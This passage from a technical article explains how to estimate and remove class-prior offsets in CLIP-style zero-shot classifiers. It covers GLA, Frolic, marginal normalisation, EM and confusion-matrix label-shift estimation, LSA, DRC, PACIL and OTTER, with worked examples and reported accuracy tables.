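Perfect density ratios would give a uniform q. Their softmax is the posterior for equally common classes, so its average over a balanced set is 1/K for each class. The uniform distribution therefore solves the equation. With two classes, this requires the columns to mirror each other, as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) do. The estimator is therefore equally valid under both readings. Zhu, Cui and colleagues interpret q as the pretraining frequencies, but solving the equation only gives the prior that the scores imply.

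They tested whether q recovers real training frequencies. They took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, varied the share of one class from 0.1 to 0.9, trained a network on each mixture and estimated the mixture from the test images alone. Both estimators came close to the true values, but the shortcut did not. However, the network was a supervised classifier, whose outputs can correctly be read as posterior probabilities. Settling the question for CLIP would require the same experiment on a contrastive model with known caption frequencies.

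The second estimator works better with few labels. Zhu, Cui and colleagues prove a limit on its error that shrinks with the square root of N, the number of images per class:

$$\|\hat q - q\|_1 \le c\,\sqrt{\frac{K^2}{2N}\,\ln\frac{2K^2}{\delta}}$$

The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and c is a constant that depends on P. The bound is far too loose to be useful for ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, 16 images per class and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 740, while the error on the left-hand side cannot exceed 2. The evidence that the method works with few images comes from the experiments.

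### When GLA's combination is optimal

GLA's final step adds the corrected zero-shot scores to the scores of a classifier fine-tuned on labelled data, after subtracting the log class frequencies of that data:

$$s_{\text{GLA}} = s_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \log \pi^{\text{train}} + s_{\text{zero-shot}} - \beta$$

Zhu, Cui and colleagues prove that, on a balanced target population, no other function of the two models' outputs has a lower error rate. The proof relies on several assumptions that real models only partly meet.

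One assumption is that the two models' outputs are independent once the true label is known. This is doubtful because the fine-tuned model starts from CLIP's weights. A blurred photograph is likely to mislead both. Zhu, Cui and colleagues justify the assumption with earlier findings that the two kinds of model make diverse predictions, but predictions can be diverse without being independent.

If the outputs overlap, adding them counts some evidence twice. In the extreme case, two identical models both put "dog" ahead of "wolf" by 3. Their sum puts it ahead by 6, which raises the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.998 without any new evidence. On a balanced population, the chosen label stays the same. In the wolf reserve, the log prior lowers the lead of "dog" by 4.6, so the lead should be −1.6 but comes out as +1.4, and the label changes from "wolf" to "dog".

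The proof also assumes that each model's outputs are correct posteriors for its own training population. CLIP's confusion patterns violate this assumption. If a high score for "wolf" together with a fairly high score for "husky" usually meant a husky, a rule that used this pattern would beat any rule that only subtracts constants. Finally, the proof requires that each class's images have the same distribution in pretraining, fine-tuning and use, and that β is known exactly.

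In 2023, the GLA combination still performed well on ImageNet with ViT-B/16. It was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the fine-tuned model alone and 81.7% for WiSE-FT, an earlier method that averages the two models' parameters. On the third of classes with the lowest estimated offset, WiSE-FT did worse than the fine-tuned model (76.4% against 77.3%), while GLA did better (78.8%). Zhu, Cui and colleagues also tried weighting the two models unequally, but equal weights worked best, as the theory predicts. These results support using the combination to choose labels, but they don't show that its percentages are calibrated.

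### Estimating the offset without labels

Frolic solves the same equation, written as (S − I)β = 0, but replaces the true labels with the model's predictions. It assigns each unlabelled image to its highest-scoring class, averages the softmax outputs within each assigned class to build the table S, solves for the implicit prior and subtracts its logarithm from the scores. It then reassigns the images using the corrected scores and repeats the process until the estimated prior stops changing. On ImageNet, accuracy levelled off after 6 rounds and the estimate after 10.

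The guessed labels can distort the estimate. Suppose the camera classifier has only two possible outputs, odds of 19 to 1 for or against the rare species, and an added offset multiplies the odds of "rare" by 3. With true labels, the equation returns exactly 3. With guessed labels, it returns 7.9, because every image is treated as a clear member of the class that the model predicted. Subtracting this estimate turns a probability that should be 0.95 into 0.88. Repeating the process doesn't help, since the corrected scores produce the same guesses. The example is artificial, but it shows that an estimate can be stable and still wrong. Also, if the model never predicts a class, there are no images from which to compute that class's column of S.

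Zhu, Zhu and colleagues measured how much accuracy Frolic loses in total to its guesses by running it with the true labels. Its average accuracy over eleven collections rose from 70.9% to 71.9%. A version that used the shortcut described above, taking the average prediction on the test images as the prior, reached 69.3%, and unmodified CLIP reached 65.4%. Frolic also uses a second classifier that models each class's image embeddings as a Gaussian distribution, so its margin over the shortcut may not come entirely from the better estimate of the offset.

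The next table shows how much subtracting the offset improved plain CLIP, without a fine-tuned model or Frolic's second classifier. GLA used 16 labelled images per class for the eleven collections.

| Offset from | CLIP model | Test data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLA, error minimisation | RN50 | Eleven collections | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| GLA, q = Pq | RN50 | Eleven collections | 59.1% | 62.0% |
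| GLA, q = Pq | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 63.2% | 65.6% |
| Frolic | ViT-B/16 | Ten collections | 65.1% | 68.4% |
| Frolic | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 68.7% | 69.7% |
| Frolic | ViT-B/16 | Five ImageNet variants | 58.5% | 61.2% |
| Frolic | ViT-L/14 | Ten collections | 72.0% | 75.1% |
| Frolic | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 76.2% |

The correction adds little running time. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues report that all of Frolic took 6.5 minutes on ImageNet, compared with 6 minutes for plain CLIP and 6 hours for test-time prompt tuning. When they applied the offset after adding the second classifier, it raised accuracy on the ten collections by only 0.7 points instead of 3.3. The second classifier had apparently removed part of the same error, so the gains from different methods are not additive.

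Offsets also transfer between related models to some extent. Zhu, Cui and colleagues estimated them on ViT-B/32, where the q = Pq method gained 2.4 points on ImageNet, and used them unchanged on two larger CLIP models. ViT-B/16 improved from 68.3% to 69.4% and ViT-L/14 from 75.6% to 76.4%. They attribute this to the shared pretraining data, but the models also used the same class names, so the offsets could also come from the wording of those names.

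All these gains come from early work in 2023 and 2024 on CLIP models that OpenAI had already released, so the gain for a newer model needs a separate estimate. More recent methods often combine the offset with other corrections. For instance, *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* first shifts the image embeddings to fit the new domain and then adjusts the scores with a class prior estimated from unlabelled images.

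### Averages over background images

Another way to find an offset is to measure how high a prompt scores on images in general. If "a photo of a wolf" scores highly on kitchens, beaches and car parks as well as on wolves, some of its score doesn't depend on whether the image shows a wolf. Marginal normalisation subtracts a summary of the prompt's scores on these general images.

The density-ratio derivation determines which summary to use. Suppose a trained score equals the log density ratio plus a text-dependent error h(t), the free term that the text-to-image half of training leaves open. Averaging the exponentiated score over images from the pretraining distribution gives

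$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\left[e^{s(x,t)}\right] = e^{h(t)} \int p(x)\,\frac{p(x \mid t)}{p(x)}\,dx = e^{h(t)}$$

The integral equals 1 because p(x | t) is a probability distribution. The offset for each class is therefore the logarithm of its average exponentiated score over M background images:

$$\hat\beta_k = \log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \exp s(x_m, t_k)$$

The scores must include the logit scale, and any part of the score that depends only on the image must be constant. Training in both directions ensures the second condition at the optimum.

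This estimator is exact in theory but unreliable for rare classes. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a corgi, and the density ratio for "corgi" is close to 1,000 on those images and close to 0 on all others. The ratio's average is 1, and it comes almost entirely from the corgi images. A sample of 20,000 images contains only about 20 of them, so the estimated average would typically be off by roughly 20%. If a species appears in one image in a million, a sample of that size would contain no examples of it 98% of the time. The estimated offset would then be far too low, and subtracting it would raise the species' score on every image.

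Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, instead averaged the raw similarities, without exponentiating them, over 20,000 images from LAION-400M, a public dataset they used as a substitute for CLIP's own pretraining data. They wanted to decide which prompt templates to weight most. Simply favouring templates with high scores had selected phrases such as "a example of a person using …" for ImageNet, whose classes are mostly unrelated to people. They got better weights by subtracting the LAION average and a similar average over the test images.

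The subtraction raised average accuracy by about half a percentage point across ImageNet, four of its variants and eleven other datasets. Nearly all the gain came from the LAION images. Using the test images alone helped little and made results worse on some datasets.

A raw average is less sensitive to a few high-scoring images, but it reflects how specific a text is as well as its offset. Suppose two prompts have no offset. The first has density ratios of 1.9 on half of all images and 0.1 on the other half, and the second has ratios of 1.1 and 0.9. Both ratios average 1, so the exponentiated method correctly gives an offset of zero. But the average log ratio is −0.83 for the first prompt and about −0.005 for the second. Subtracting these averages would raise the first prompt by 0.83 on every image, more than doubling its odds. Lowering vague prompts relative to specific ones may be useful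 when choosing templates, but it adds an error when correcting classes.

Allingham and colleagues also checked whether common words score higher. The correlation between a word's frequency in LAION and its average similarity to ImageNet images was 0.09 before normalisation and −0.03 after. A correlation of 0.09 means that frequency explains less than 1% of the variation, which would be surprising if the scores contained the full log frequency. But they used Pearson correlation, which Wen and colleagues found unreliable for data as skewed as class frequencies on the web, so the true relation could be stronger.

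### Why the offset can depend on the kind of image

Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested the background average as a correction for classes. They used a CLIP-style model trained on public data to classify 50 photographs and 50 sketches of each of eight animals. Subtracting the LAION average raised accuracy on photographs from 97.00% to 97.50% but lowered it on sketches from 92.25% to 89.50%. Offsets fitted to each style by minimising error raised accuracy to 97.75% on photographs and 93.00% on sketches. The samples are small, and the gain from subtracting the average is only about two photographs in 400, but the loss is about eleven sketches in 400.

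They explain the loss with a thought experiment. Pretraining data may contain as many dogs as cats overall but more sketches of dogs than of cats. A model trained on it would favour "dog" for sketches, and an offset estimated from all images would not correct this bias.

The same thing happens with perfect density ratios. Suppose 20% of the dog images in the pretraining data are sketches, but only 5% of the cat images are. Being a sketch is then real evidence for "dog", with a likelihood ratio of 4. In an application where every image is a sketch, this evidence doesn't help distinguish dogs from cats, but the scores still include it, so "dog" has an offset of log 4 ≈ 1.39 over "cat". The implicit prior q would be uneven despite perfect training. An uneven q is therefore a sign of imperfect training only if the images within each class have the same distribution as in pretraining.

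An offset β estimated on images from the target domain is usually more useful than one estimated on a broad background set. A user who sorts sketches should estimate β on sketches, then re-estimate it before sorting photographs.

### Captioning and language models

The posterior reading does fit models that generate text. A captioning model estimates p(t | x), the probability of a text given the image, which is the density ratio multiplied by the text's own frequency p(t). A common phrase therefore starts with an advantage on every image. To compare how well two labels fit an image, the user has to divide by p(t):

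$$\log \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)} = \log p(t \mid x) - \log p(t)$$

For the blurred animal, a perfect captioning model would give "dog" odds of 12 to 1, and dividing by the caption frequencies would recover the density ratios of 2 and 50 that CLIP would learn directly. We can then add the log prior of the target population as usual. Wen and colleagues suggest that uneven training data may affect generative models more than contrastive ones, since other research has found that generative models' performance depends strongly on how often a fact appeared in their training data.

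A poor estimate of p(t) can make such a model less accurate. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) tested the division on generative models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. On A-OKVQA, where each question appears only once, the only available estimate was the model's average over its answers to different questions. That average correlated with correctness at 0.83 to 0.86, so it mostly reflected which answers were right, and dividing by it reduced the number of correct answers by up to 15. The paper recommends checking this correlation on labelled examples first and leaving the scores unchanged if it is clearly positive.

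## Estimating class frequencies from unlabelled data

A user who doesn't know the class frequencies can estimate them from unlabelled images of the target population. The standard methods find the frequencies that best explain the model's predictions. They work if the scores have no class offsets, or if labelled images show which mistakes the model makes. Otherwise, a class may take a large share of the predictions either because it is common or because the model scores it too high, and these two causes need opposite corrections.

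### Expectation–maximisation

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, apply expectation–maximisation (EM), a method that alternates between two steps. It starts with a guess for the class frequencies. The E-step uses the guess as the prior and computes a posterior for each image. The M-step averages these posteriors over all m images, and the averages become the new guess:

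$$p_i(k) = \frac{\left(\pi_k / \pi_k^{\text{train}}\right)\hat p(k \mid x_i)}{\sum_j \left(\pi_j / \pi_j^{\text{train}}\right)\hat p(j \mid x_i)}, \qquad \pi_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(k)$$

For a zero-shot model with ideal scores, the training frequencies in the formula are equal and cancel, so the E-step is the log-prior correction with the current estimate of the class frequencies as the prior.

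Suppose the only labels are "dog" and "wolf", and CLIP gives five pictures the probabilities of "dog" in the second column below. The user starts by assuming that both labels are equally common.

| Picture | Iteration 1, assuming 50% dogs | Iteration 2, assuming 34% dogs | After convergence, assuming 18% dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
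| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

In the first iteration, the E-step leaves the probabilities unchanged, and their average gives a new guess of 34%. For picture A, the odds of "dog" were 9 to 1. The second E-step multiplies them by 0.34/0.66, which gives 4.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.82. The new average is 26%, the next two are 22% and 20%, and the estimate settles at about 18%, where the average posterior equals the prior used to compute it.

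The simple average of the original predictions, 34%, is too close to one half because each prediction is still based on equal class shares. EM removes that assumption step by step and converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate, the class frequencies that make the observed images most probable. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the log-likelihood is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum. Each iteration is fast because it uses only the saved predictions, not the images. However, a class whose estimated frequency starts at zero stays at zero, because the E-step multiplies by the current estimate.

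### The confusion-matrix method

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the classifier's known error rates instead of its probabilities. On labelled images from a source population, the user measures how often the classifier predicts class i when the truth is class j. If only the class frequencies change, these rates stay the same in the target population, so

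$$P_{\text{target}}(\text{predict } i) = \sum_{j} P(\text{predict } i \mid \text{true class } j)\; \pi_j$$

The left-hand side is the share of unlabelled target images that receive label i. K classes give K equations in K unknowns, which the user solves for π by inverting the matrix of error rates.

The wildlife camera from earlier labels 95% of the pictures of each species correctly. If it labels 5.9% of new pictures "rare", then 0.059 = 0.95π + 0.05(1 − π), where π is the rare species' share of the pictures. Solving for π gives 1%. The calculation doesn't use the classifier's probabilities. An offset that makes the classifier choose "rare" too often doesn't bias the estimate either, because it also raises the measured false-alarm rate. The method can therefore distinguish a class that is common from one that the classifier scores too highly.

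Measuring a classifier's error rates requires labelled data. The developer of a supervised classifier can set aside some of the training data for this, but a zero-shot user has only a list of class names. CLIP's pretraining captions cannot fill the gap, because they are not class labels and OpenAI has not published them. A public benchmark with the same classes might work, but only if its images resemble those in the target population.

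Lipton and colleagues also require the source data to contain every class in the target population and the matrix to be invertible. If the classifier can't distinguish two breeds at all, the user can't estimate their separate frequencies from any amount of data, but can merge them into one class and still estimate the others. If the classifier can distinguish a class but never ranks it first, averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its top labels may solve the problem.

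The estimate can be negative for rare classes. If the camera flagged only 4.5% of the pictures, less than its 5% false-alarm rate, the equation would give −0.6%. Lipton and colleagues set negative values to zero.

### What miscalibration does to each method

EM assumes that the classifier's whole list of probabilities is calibrated, not just the top label's probability. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that EM's estimate converges to the true frequencies if this assumption holds and the confusion matrix is invertible. It also gives a two-class example in which an uncalibrated classifier makes EM converge to the wrong answer, with an error proportional to both the miscalibration and the shift in class frequencies.

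A similar case shows how this happens. Suppose a classifier is right with probability p on each of two classes but always states a confidence of a. If EM assumes equal source frequencies, its estimate from a very large sample satisfies

$$\hat\pi - \tfrac12 = \frac{2p-1}{2a-1}\left(\pi - \tfrac12\right)$$

unless this would put it below 0 or above 1, in which case it stops at the limit. An overconfident classifier therefore pulls the estimate towards one half. If the camera classifier stated 0.99 instead of the correct 0.95, EM would estimate that 5% of the pictures show the rare species, when the true figure is 1%. If it stated 0.94, EM would estimate zero. A small calibration error that would hardly matter for balanced classes can thus ruin the estimate for a rare one.

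More unlabelled images reduce EM's sampling error but not the error caused by poor calibration. Garg and colleagues bound the total error by the sum of a sampling term, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of target images, and a calibration term, which doesn't depend on that number.

Miscalibration doesn't bias the confusion-matrix method in this way, but the method is less precise than well-calibrated EM. Its basic version treats a prediction made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99%. Garg and colleagues found that calibrated EM had 2 to 10 times lower mean squared error because it uses this confidence information. When they gave EM only the top label for each example, it did about as well as the confusion-matrix method.

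The table shows how much calibration mattered in experiments by Alexandari and colleagues. They changed the class frequencies of test sets and measured the mean squared error in the estimated ratio of each class's new frequency to its old one. The confusion-matrix column uses uncalibrated average probabilities.

| Data | Labelled images, and target images | EM, uncalibrated | EM, one temperature | EM, temperature and class constants | Confusion matrix |
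|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strong shift | 8,000 each | 0.0080 | 0.0069 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-100, strong shift | 10,000 each | 1.72 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Retinal images, from 73% to 90% healthy | 1,500 labelled | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.010 | 0.026 |

Without calibration, EM did worse than the confusion-matrix method on all three datasets. Calibrating with a single temperature helped a lot on CIFAR-100 but little on the other two. EM beat the confusion-matrix method on all three only when the calibration included a constant for each class. On the retinal images, applying the estimated frequencies raised accuracy by 1.6 points without calibration and by 3.7 points with the class constants. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes EM with this kind of calibration as the best-performing method. It says EM also needs a reasonably accurate classifier,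 a condition that later work rarely mentions.

These were supervised classifiers with labelled data for calibration. In CLIP, the class constants correspond to the offsets β, so a zero-shot user who runs EM with equal source frequencies assumes that every offset is zero.

### A common class or an over-scored one

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 pictures of dogs and wolves, 650 as "wolf" and 350 as "dog", always with a confidence of 0.80. Two quite different populations could produce this result.

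In one set of 1,000 pictures of wolves and dogs, 750 show wolves and the scores are ideal. The classifier is right 80% of the time on each animal, so it labels 650 pictures "wolf", of which 600 show wolves and 50 show dogs. In another set, there are 500 pictures of each animal, but an offset multiplies the odds of "wolf" by 1.71. The classifier again labels 650 pictures "wolf", but 455 show wolves and 195 show dogs.

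EM estimates 75% wolves in both cases because it receives the same predictions. The table shows how the log odds of "wolf" change if the user then adds log π̂ to the scores, as Bayes' rule requires for ideal scores, or subtracts it to remove bias.

| | Wolves are common | "Wolf" is over-scored |
|---|---|---|
| True share of wolves | 75% | 50% |
| Correct probability after the label "wolf" | 0.92 | 0.70 |
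| Correct probability of a wolf after the label "dog" | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Error with no correction | 1.10 too low | 0.54 too high |
| Error after adding log π̂ | 0 | 1.64 too high |
| Error after subtracting log π̂ | 2.20 too low | 0.56 too low |

If wolves are common, subtracting the EM estimate, log 3, from the "wolf" score doubles the error from 1.10 to 2.20, so a picture that should have a 92% chance of showing a wolf gets 57%. If "wolf" is over-scored instead, adding log 3 triples the error. Subtracting it doesn't help, because log 3 is about twice the offset and leaves an error about as large in the other direction. The right correction is to subtract log 1.71, which brings the average probability of "wolf" to 50%, but the user would have to know that the classes were equally common.

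Scores alone can't determine the class frequencies, in this example or in general. For any set of scores and any list of positive class frequencies, there are constants that make the average prediction match the list. The adjusted predictions could then be the true posteriors, and the constants imply offsets that would explain the original scores. The user therefore needs to assume something about the offsets, as EM does, or about the frequencies, as the methods that remove bias do, or find further evidence.

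Offsets have little effect on EM's estimates when the classes are easy to tell apart. If every picture has odds of a million to one for the right animal, an offset that doubles or halves those odds hardly changes the posteriors, and their average stays close to the true share. The ambiguity matters most when pictures are blurred or classes are similar.

### LSA and DRC both lower the classes they find common

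Label Shift Aware adaptation (LSA), by Han and colleagues, estimates class frequencies for CLIP while images arrive one at a time. It saves CLIP's predictions but not the images. For each new image it runs EM on the predictions so far, assuming that the source frequencies are equal. Its M-step mixes the average posterior with a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over possible class frequencies whose parameters α act like counts of imaginary images:

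$$\pi_k \leftarrow \lambda_t\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{t} p_i(k) + (1-\lambda_t)\,\frac{\alpha_k - 1}{\sum_j (\alpha_j - 1)}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{t}{N}\,\lambda_0$$

Here t is the number of images so far, N is the length of the whole stream, and λ₀ is a setting between 0 and 1. The estimate relies on the prior at first and gives the images more weight later. The formula requires knowing N in advance, which isn't possible for a camera that runs indefinitely.

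EM's own posterior multiplies each class's probability by its estimated frequency. LSA's final correction divides by it instead:

$$\tilde p(k \mid x) \propto \hat p(k \mid x) / \pi_k$$

Dividing by π is the opposite of what the label-shift argument in the same paper implies. Han and colleagues cite earlier work on long-tailed recognition for this step, but in that field the divisor is the class frequency in the training data. Here π estimates the frequencies in the target population, so dividing by it lowers the scores of classes that appear to be common there. This bias correction makes sense only if the target classes are roughly balanced.

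Most of the test collections are balanced. On ImageNet, which is exactly balanced, LSA raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.6 points with five image encoders, for example from 68.81% to 71.30% with ViT-B/16. That was 0.4 to 0.6 points better than OnZeta, an earlier method for image streams. Across 13 other collections, average accuracy rose from 55.62% to 58.15% with ResNet-50 and from 65.96% to 67.28% with ViT-B/16. Because the true class frequencies in ImageNet are equal, a perfect estimate of them would have changed nothing, so the gains there must come from removing errors in the scores.

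DRC, the method in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, states openly that it removes the model's class preference. It first groups the unlabelled image embeddings with a Gaussian mixture, which gives each image a degree of membership in every group. From each embedding it subtracts a multiple of the group averages, weighted by membership, to reduce features that belong to the domain and not to the class, such as the look of satellite images. It then averages the predictions over the n unlabelled images, giving confident ones more weight:

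$$\hat\pi_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, p_i(k)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}, \qquad w_i = 1 - \frac{H_i}{\log K}$$

The entropy H measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the K classes. With two classes, a prediction of 0.99 has a weight of 0.92 and one of 0.60 has a weight of 0.03. DRC then subtracts log π̂ from the scores.

DRC raised average accuracy across ten datasets from 64.59% to 68.72% with ViT-B/16, and from 56.63% to 61.70% with ResNet-50. With ViT-B/16, the prior correction alone achieved most of the gain, reaching 68.35%, while recentring alone reached 67.01%. Some of the gain may have other sources, because DRC averages each image with its mirror image and uses prompts written for each dataset, while the figures for plain CLIP come from an earlier paper. DRC also relied on some labels, since the number of groups and the strength of the recentring were chosen by accuracy on labelled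 validation images.

Subtracting log π̂ raises both methods' scores on balanced benchmarks, which cannot show the harm it does elsewhere. Caltech101 is a better test because its most common class is 49 times as common as its rarest. The table compares the change in accuracy on Caltech101 with the average change.

| Method | Image encoder | Change on Caltech101 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
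| LSA | ResNet-50 | −0.32 | +2.53 |
| LSA | ViT-B/16 | +0.55 | +1.32 |
| DRC | ResNet-50 | +0.73 | +5.07 |
| DRC | ViT-B/16 | −1.38 | +4.13 |

All four changes are below average, as expected if the methods penalise classes that really are common. But this is weak evidence, because CLIP already does well on this collection, which leaves less to gain, and recentring may have caused the fall with DRC.

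### Using the images to decide

*Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* addresses the ambiguity. Its method, PACIL, uses only class names and unlabelled images to train a classifier on groups of new classes that arrive one after another.

For each group of classes, PACIL computes two sets of predictions. The raw set is CLIP's usual softmax output, which is appropriate if the uneven shares are real. For the debiased set, PACIL adds a constant to each class's scores so that all classes receive the same total probability, which is appropriate if the uneven shares come from the class names.

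PACIL then checks whether the images themselves support the uneven shares. Pictures of the same class tend to have similar embeddings, so it fits one cluster per class and updates each image's probabilities according to how close the image is to each cluster. This test starts from the debiased predictions, which favour no class overall. If the updated shares become uneven again in the same way as the raw ones, the unevenness must have come from the images. With $\bar p$ for the average raw prediction, $\bar q$ for the average after clustering, and u for equal shares, PACIL computes

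$$r = \frac{\langle \bar q - u,\; \bar p - u\rangle}{\lVert \bar p - u \rVert^2}$$

and keeps the raw predictions if r is above one half. That happens exactly when the shares after clustering are closer to the raw shares than to equal ones.

In the example with 1,000 pictures, the average raw probability of "wolf" is 0.59. If clustering moved the debiased share from 0.50 to 0.56, r would be 0.06/0.09 ≈ 0.67, and PACIL would keep the raw predictions. If clustering moved it only to 0.52, r would be 0.02/0.09 ≈ 0.22, and PACIL would use the debiased predictions.

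The paper tested the rule by replacing it with a fixed choice on three collections. Always using the raw predictions lowered accuracy by 5.26 points on Aircraft, where the classes are balanced and CLIP's bias comes from the class names. On SUN, a scene collection with classes of unequal size, accuracy fell by 4.07 points when the debiased predictions were always used. The rule matched the better choice on both. On UCF, a collection of human actions, its choice varied between groups of classes, and it gained 0.18 points over the better fixed choice. The rule therefore helps mainly by guarding against the wrong choice of correction.

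The rule works only if the clusters correspond to the classes. If dogs and wolves look alike but day and night pictures look different, the clusters may separate day from night. PACIL also chooses between two extremes, so it has no suitable option when one class is common and another is over-scored. Keeping the raw predictions also doesn't correct them for the class frequencies. If 75% of the pictures show wolves, the raw probability of 0.80 is better than a debiased one, but it is still below the correct 0.92.

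Changes in the shares of predicted labels over time are also evidence about class frequencies. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these shares change if and only if the class frequencies change. If the model, prompts and kind of image stay the same from March to June, so does any offset. A rise in the share of "wolf" labels from 50% to 65% over that period therefore probably means that wolves have become more common, even if the user can't tell how common they were in March.

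### How much data the estimate needs

The number of unlabelled images needed depends on how rare the class is. The table gives the range that would contain the estimate from the confusion-matrix equation about 95% of the time if the camera's error rates were exactly 5% for both species.

| Unlabelled pictures | True share 50% | True share 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46.6% to 53.4% | 0 to 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 48.9% to 51.1% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
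| 100,000 | 49.7% to 50.3% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A sample of 1,000 pictures is enough to estimate class frequencies when the classes are balanced, but the estimate for the rare species can be off by 50% even with 10,000. Calibrated EM would do somewhat better because it also uses the strength of each prediction.

The error rates are also uncertain. If the measured false-alarm rate were 5.5% instead of 5%, the estimate for the rare species would drop from 1% to 0.45%. Measuring that rate to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 labelled pictures of the common species. Lipton and colleagues recommend a labelled set with equal numbers of each class when the future frequencies are unknown.

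With many classes and few images, EM may estimate that some classes don't occur at all, and the corrected classifier can then never predict them. Sun, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, avoid this by adding a pseudo-count to each class's expected count in the M-step:

$$\pi_k \leftarrow \frac{a_k + \sum_i p_i(k)}{\sum_j a_j + m}$$

With 1,000 images, 50 species and a pseudo-count of 1 for each species, a species with an expected count of zero gets a frequency of about 0.1%. Equal pseudo-counts also pull all the estimates towards equal shares. With 1,000 images and 1,000 classes, a pseudo-count of 1 would give equal shares as much weight as the data. If last year's records are available, the user can set the pseudo-counts in proportion to them instead.

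A small labelled sample from the target population can show whether a class is common or the classifier over-scores it. In the example with 1,000 pictures, the user could label 50 at random. About 37 or 38 would show wolves if wolves were common, and about 25 if the classifier over-scored "wolf". Concluding that wolves are common whenever at least 32 of the 50 pictures show them would be right about 97% of the time in either case.

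Labelling a random sample works poorly for rare classes, since 100 random pictures would contain one picture of the rare species on average. Labelling some of the pictures the classifier flagged works better. Of the 590 flagged among 10,000, about 16% show the rare species. Labelling 100 of them would put the share of rare pictures in the whole set at roughly 0.5% to 1.4%, which is about as precise as the estimate from 10,000 unlabelled pictures with perfectly known error rates. This method doesn't require calibrated scores, but it leaves out the few rare pictures the classifier missed.

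With a larger labelled sample, the user can fit a temperature and a constant for each class before running EM. Alexandari and colleagues found that fitting these on 500 labelled retinal images reduced the error from 0.090 to 0.023 when the share of healthy eyes rose to 90%. When that share fell to 50%, the same calibration raised the error from 0.35 to 0.40, but with 1,500 examples it made almost no difference. Five hundred labels may therefore be too few to fit the constants reliably, even with only five classes.

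## Forcing predictions to match a stated label distribution

If a user can state how common each class is, they can easily tell a common class from an over-scored one. They can adjust a batch's predictions to match the stated shares without knowing the class offsets. Some methods match the number of images given each label, and others match the average predicted probability of each class. If the scores are ideal apart from class offsets, matching the average probabilities gives the most accurate labels, but matching the label counts generally does not.

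### Labelling a batch at the lowest total cost

OTTER, which Shin and colleagues published in 2024, treats classification as optimal transport, the problem of moving goods from sources to destinations as cheaply as possible. Each of n images supplies one unit, and class j must receive $n\hat\pi_j$ units, where $\hat\pi$ is the stated distribution. The cost of giving image i the label j is $C_{ij} = -\log p_j(x_i)$, the negative log of CLIP's softmax output. A standard solver then finds the amounts $T_{ij} \ge 0$ that minimise

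$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j T_{ij} = 1, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = n\hat\pi_j$$

Each image gets the label that receives most of its unit. If the class totals are whole numbers, this amounts to choosing the labelling with the highest product of probabilities among those that match those totals.

Shin and colleagues illustrate this with two images from different classes. The model assigns labels 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for the first image, and 0.1 and 0.9 for the second.

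| Labels for the two images | Product of probabilities | Total cost | Equal shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.54 | 0.62 | No |
| 1 and 2 | 0.36 | 1.02 | Yes |
| 2 and 1 | 0.06 | 2.81 | Yes |
| 1 and 1 | 0.04 | 3.22 | No |

Picking the highest-scoring label for each image gives both images label 2, which is wrong for the first. When the labels must have equal shares, OTTER chooses the higher-scoring of the two permitted labellings, which correctly gives label 1 to the first image and label 2 to the second.

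### One offset per class

The dual of this problem, an equivalent problem with the same optimal value, has one variable $u_i$ for each image and one variable $v_j$ for each class:

$$\max_{u,v}\; \sum_i u_i + n\sum_j \hat\pi_j v_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i + v_j \le C_{ij}$$

For given values of v, the best $u_i$ is the smallest $C_{ij} - v_j$ over all classes. At the optimum, an image can send its unit only to a class that attains this minimum, which is a class with the highest

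$$\log p_j(x_i) + v_j = s(x_i, t_j) + v_j - \log \sum_k \exp s(x_i, t_k)$$

The last term is the same for every class, so OTTER adds to each class's scores its own constant, chosen to produce the stated counts, and picks the class with the highest total. In the two-image example, the constant for label 1 must exceed the constant for label 2 by at least log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 to change the first image's label, and by at most log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 to keep the second image's label the same.

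A class offset in the original scores doesn't change the result. Suppose every "wolf" score is log 3 too high. Apart from a constant for each image, this lowers the cost of every "wolf" label by log 3. All permitted labellings use "wolf" equally often, so their total costs change by the same amount and the same labelling still has the lowest total. Shin and colleagues assume that such offsets come from the pretraining frequencies, but the argument holds whatever the cause. OTTER's users therefore don't have to decide whether to read CLIP's scores as posteriors or density ratios.

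### Why the right counts can give the wrong labels

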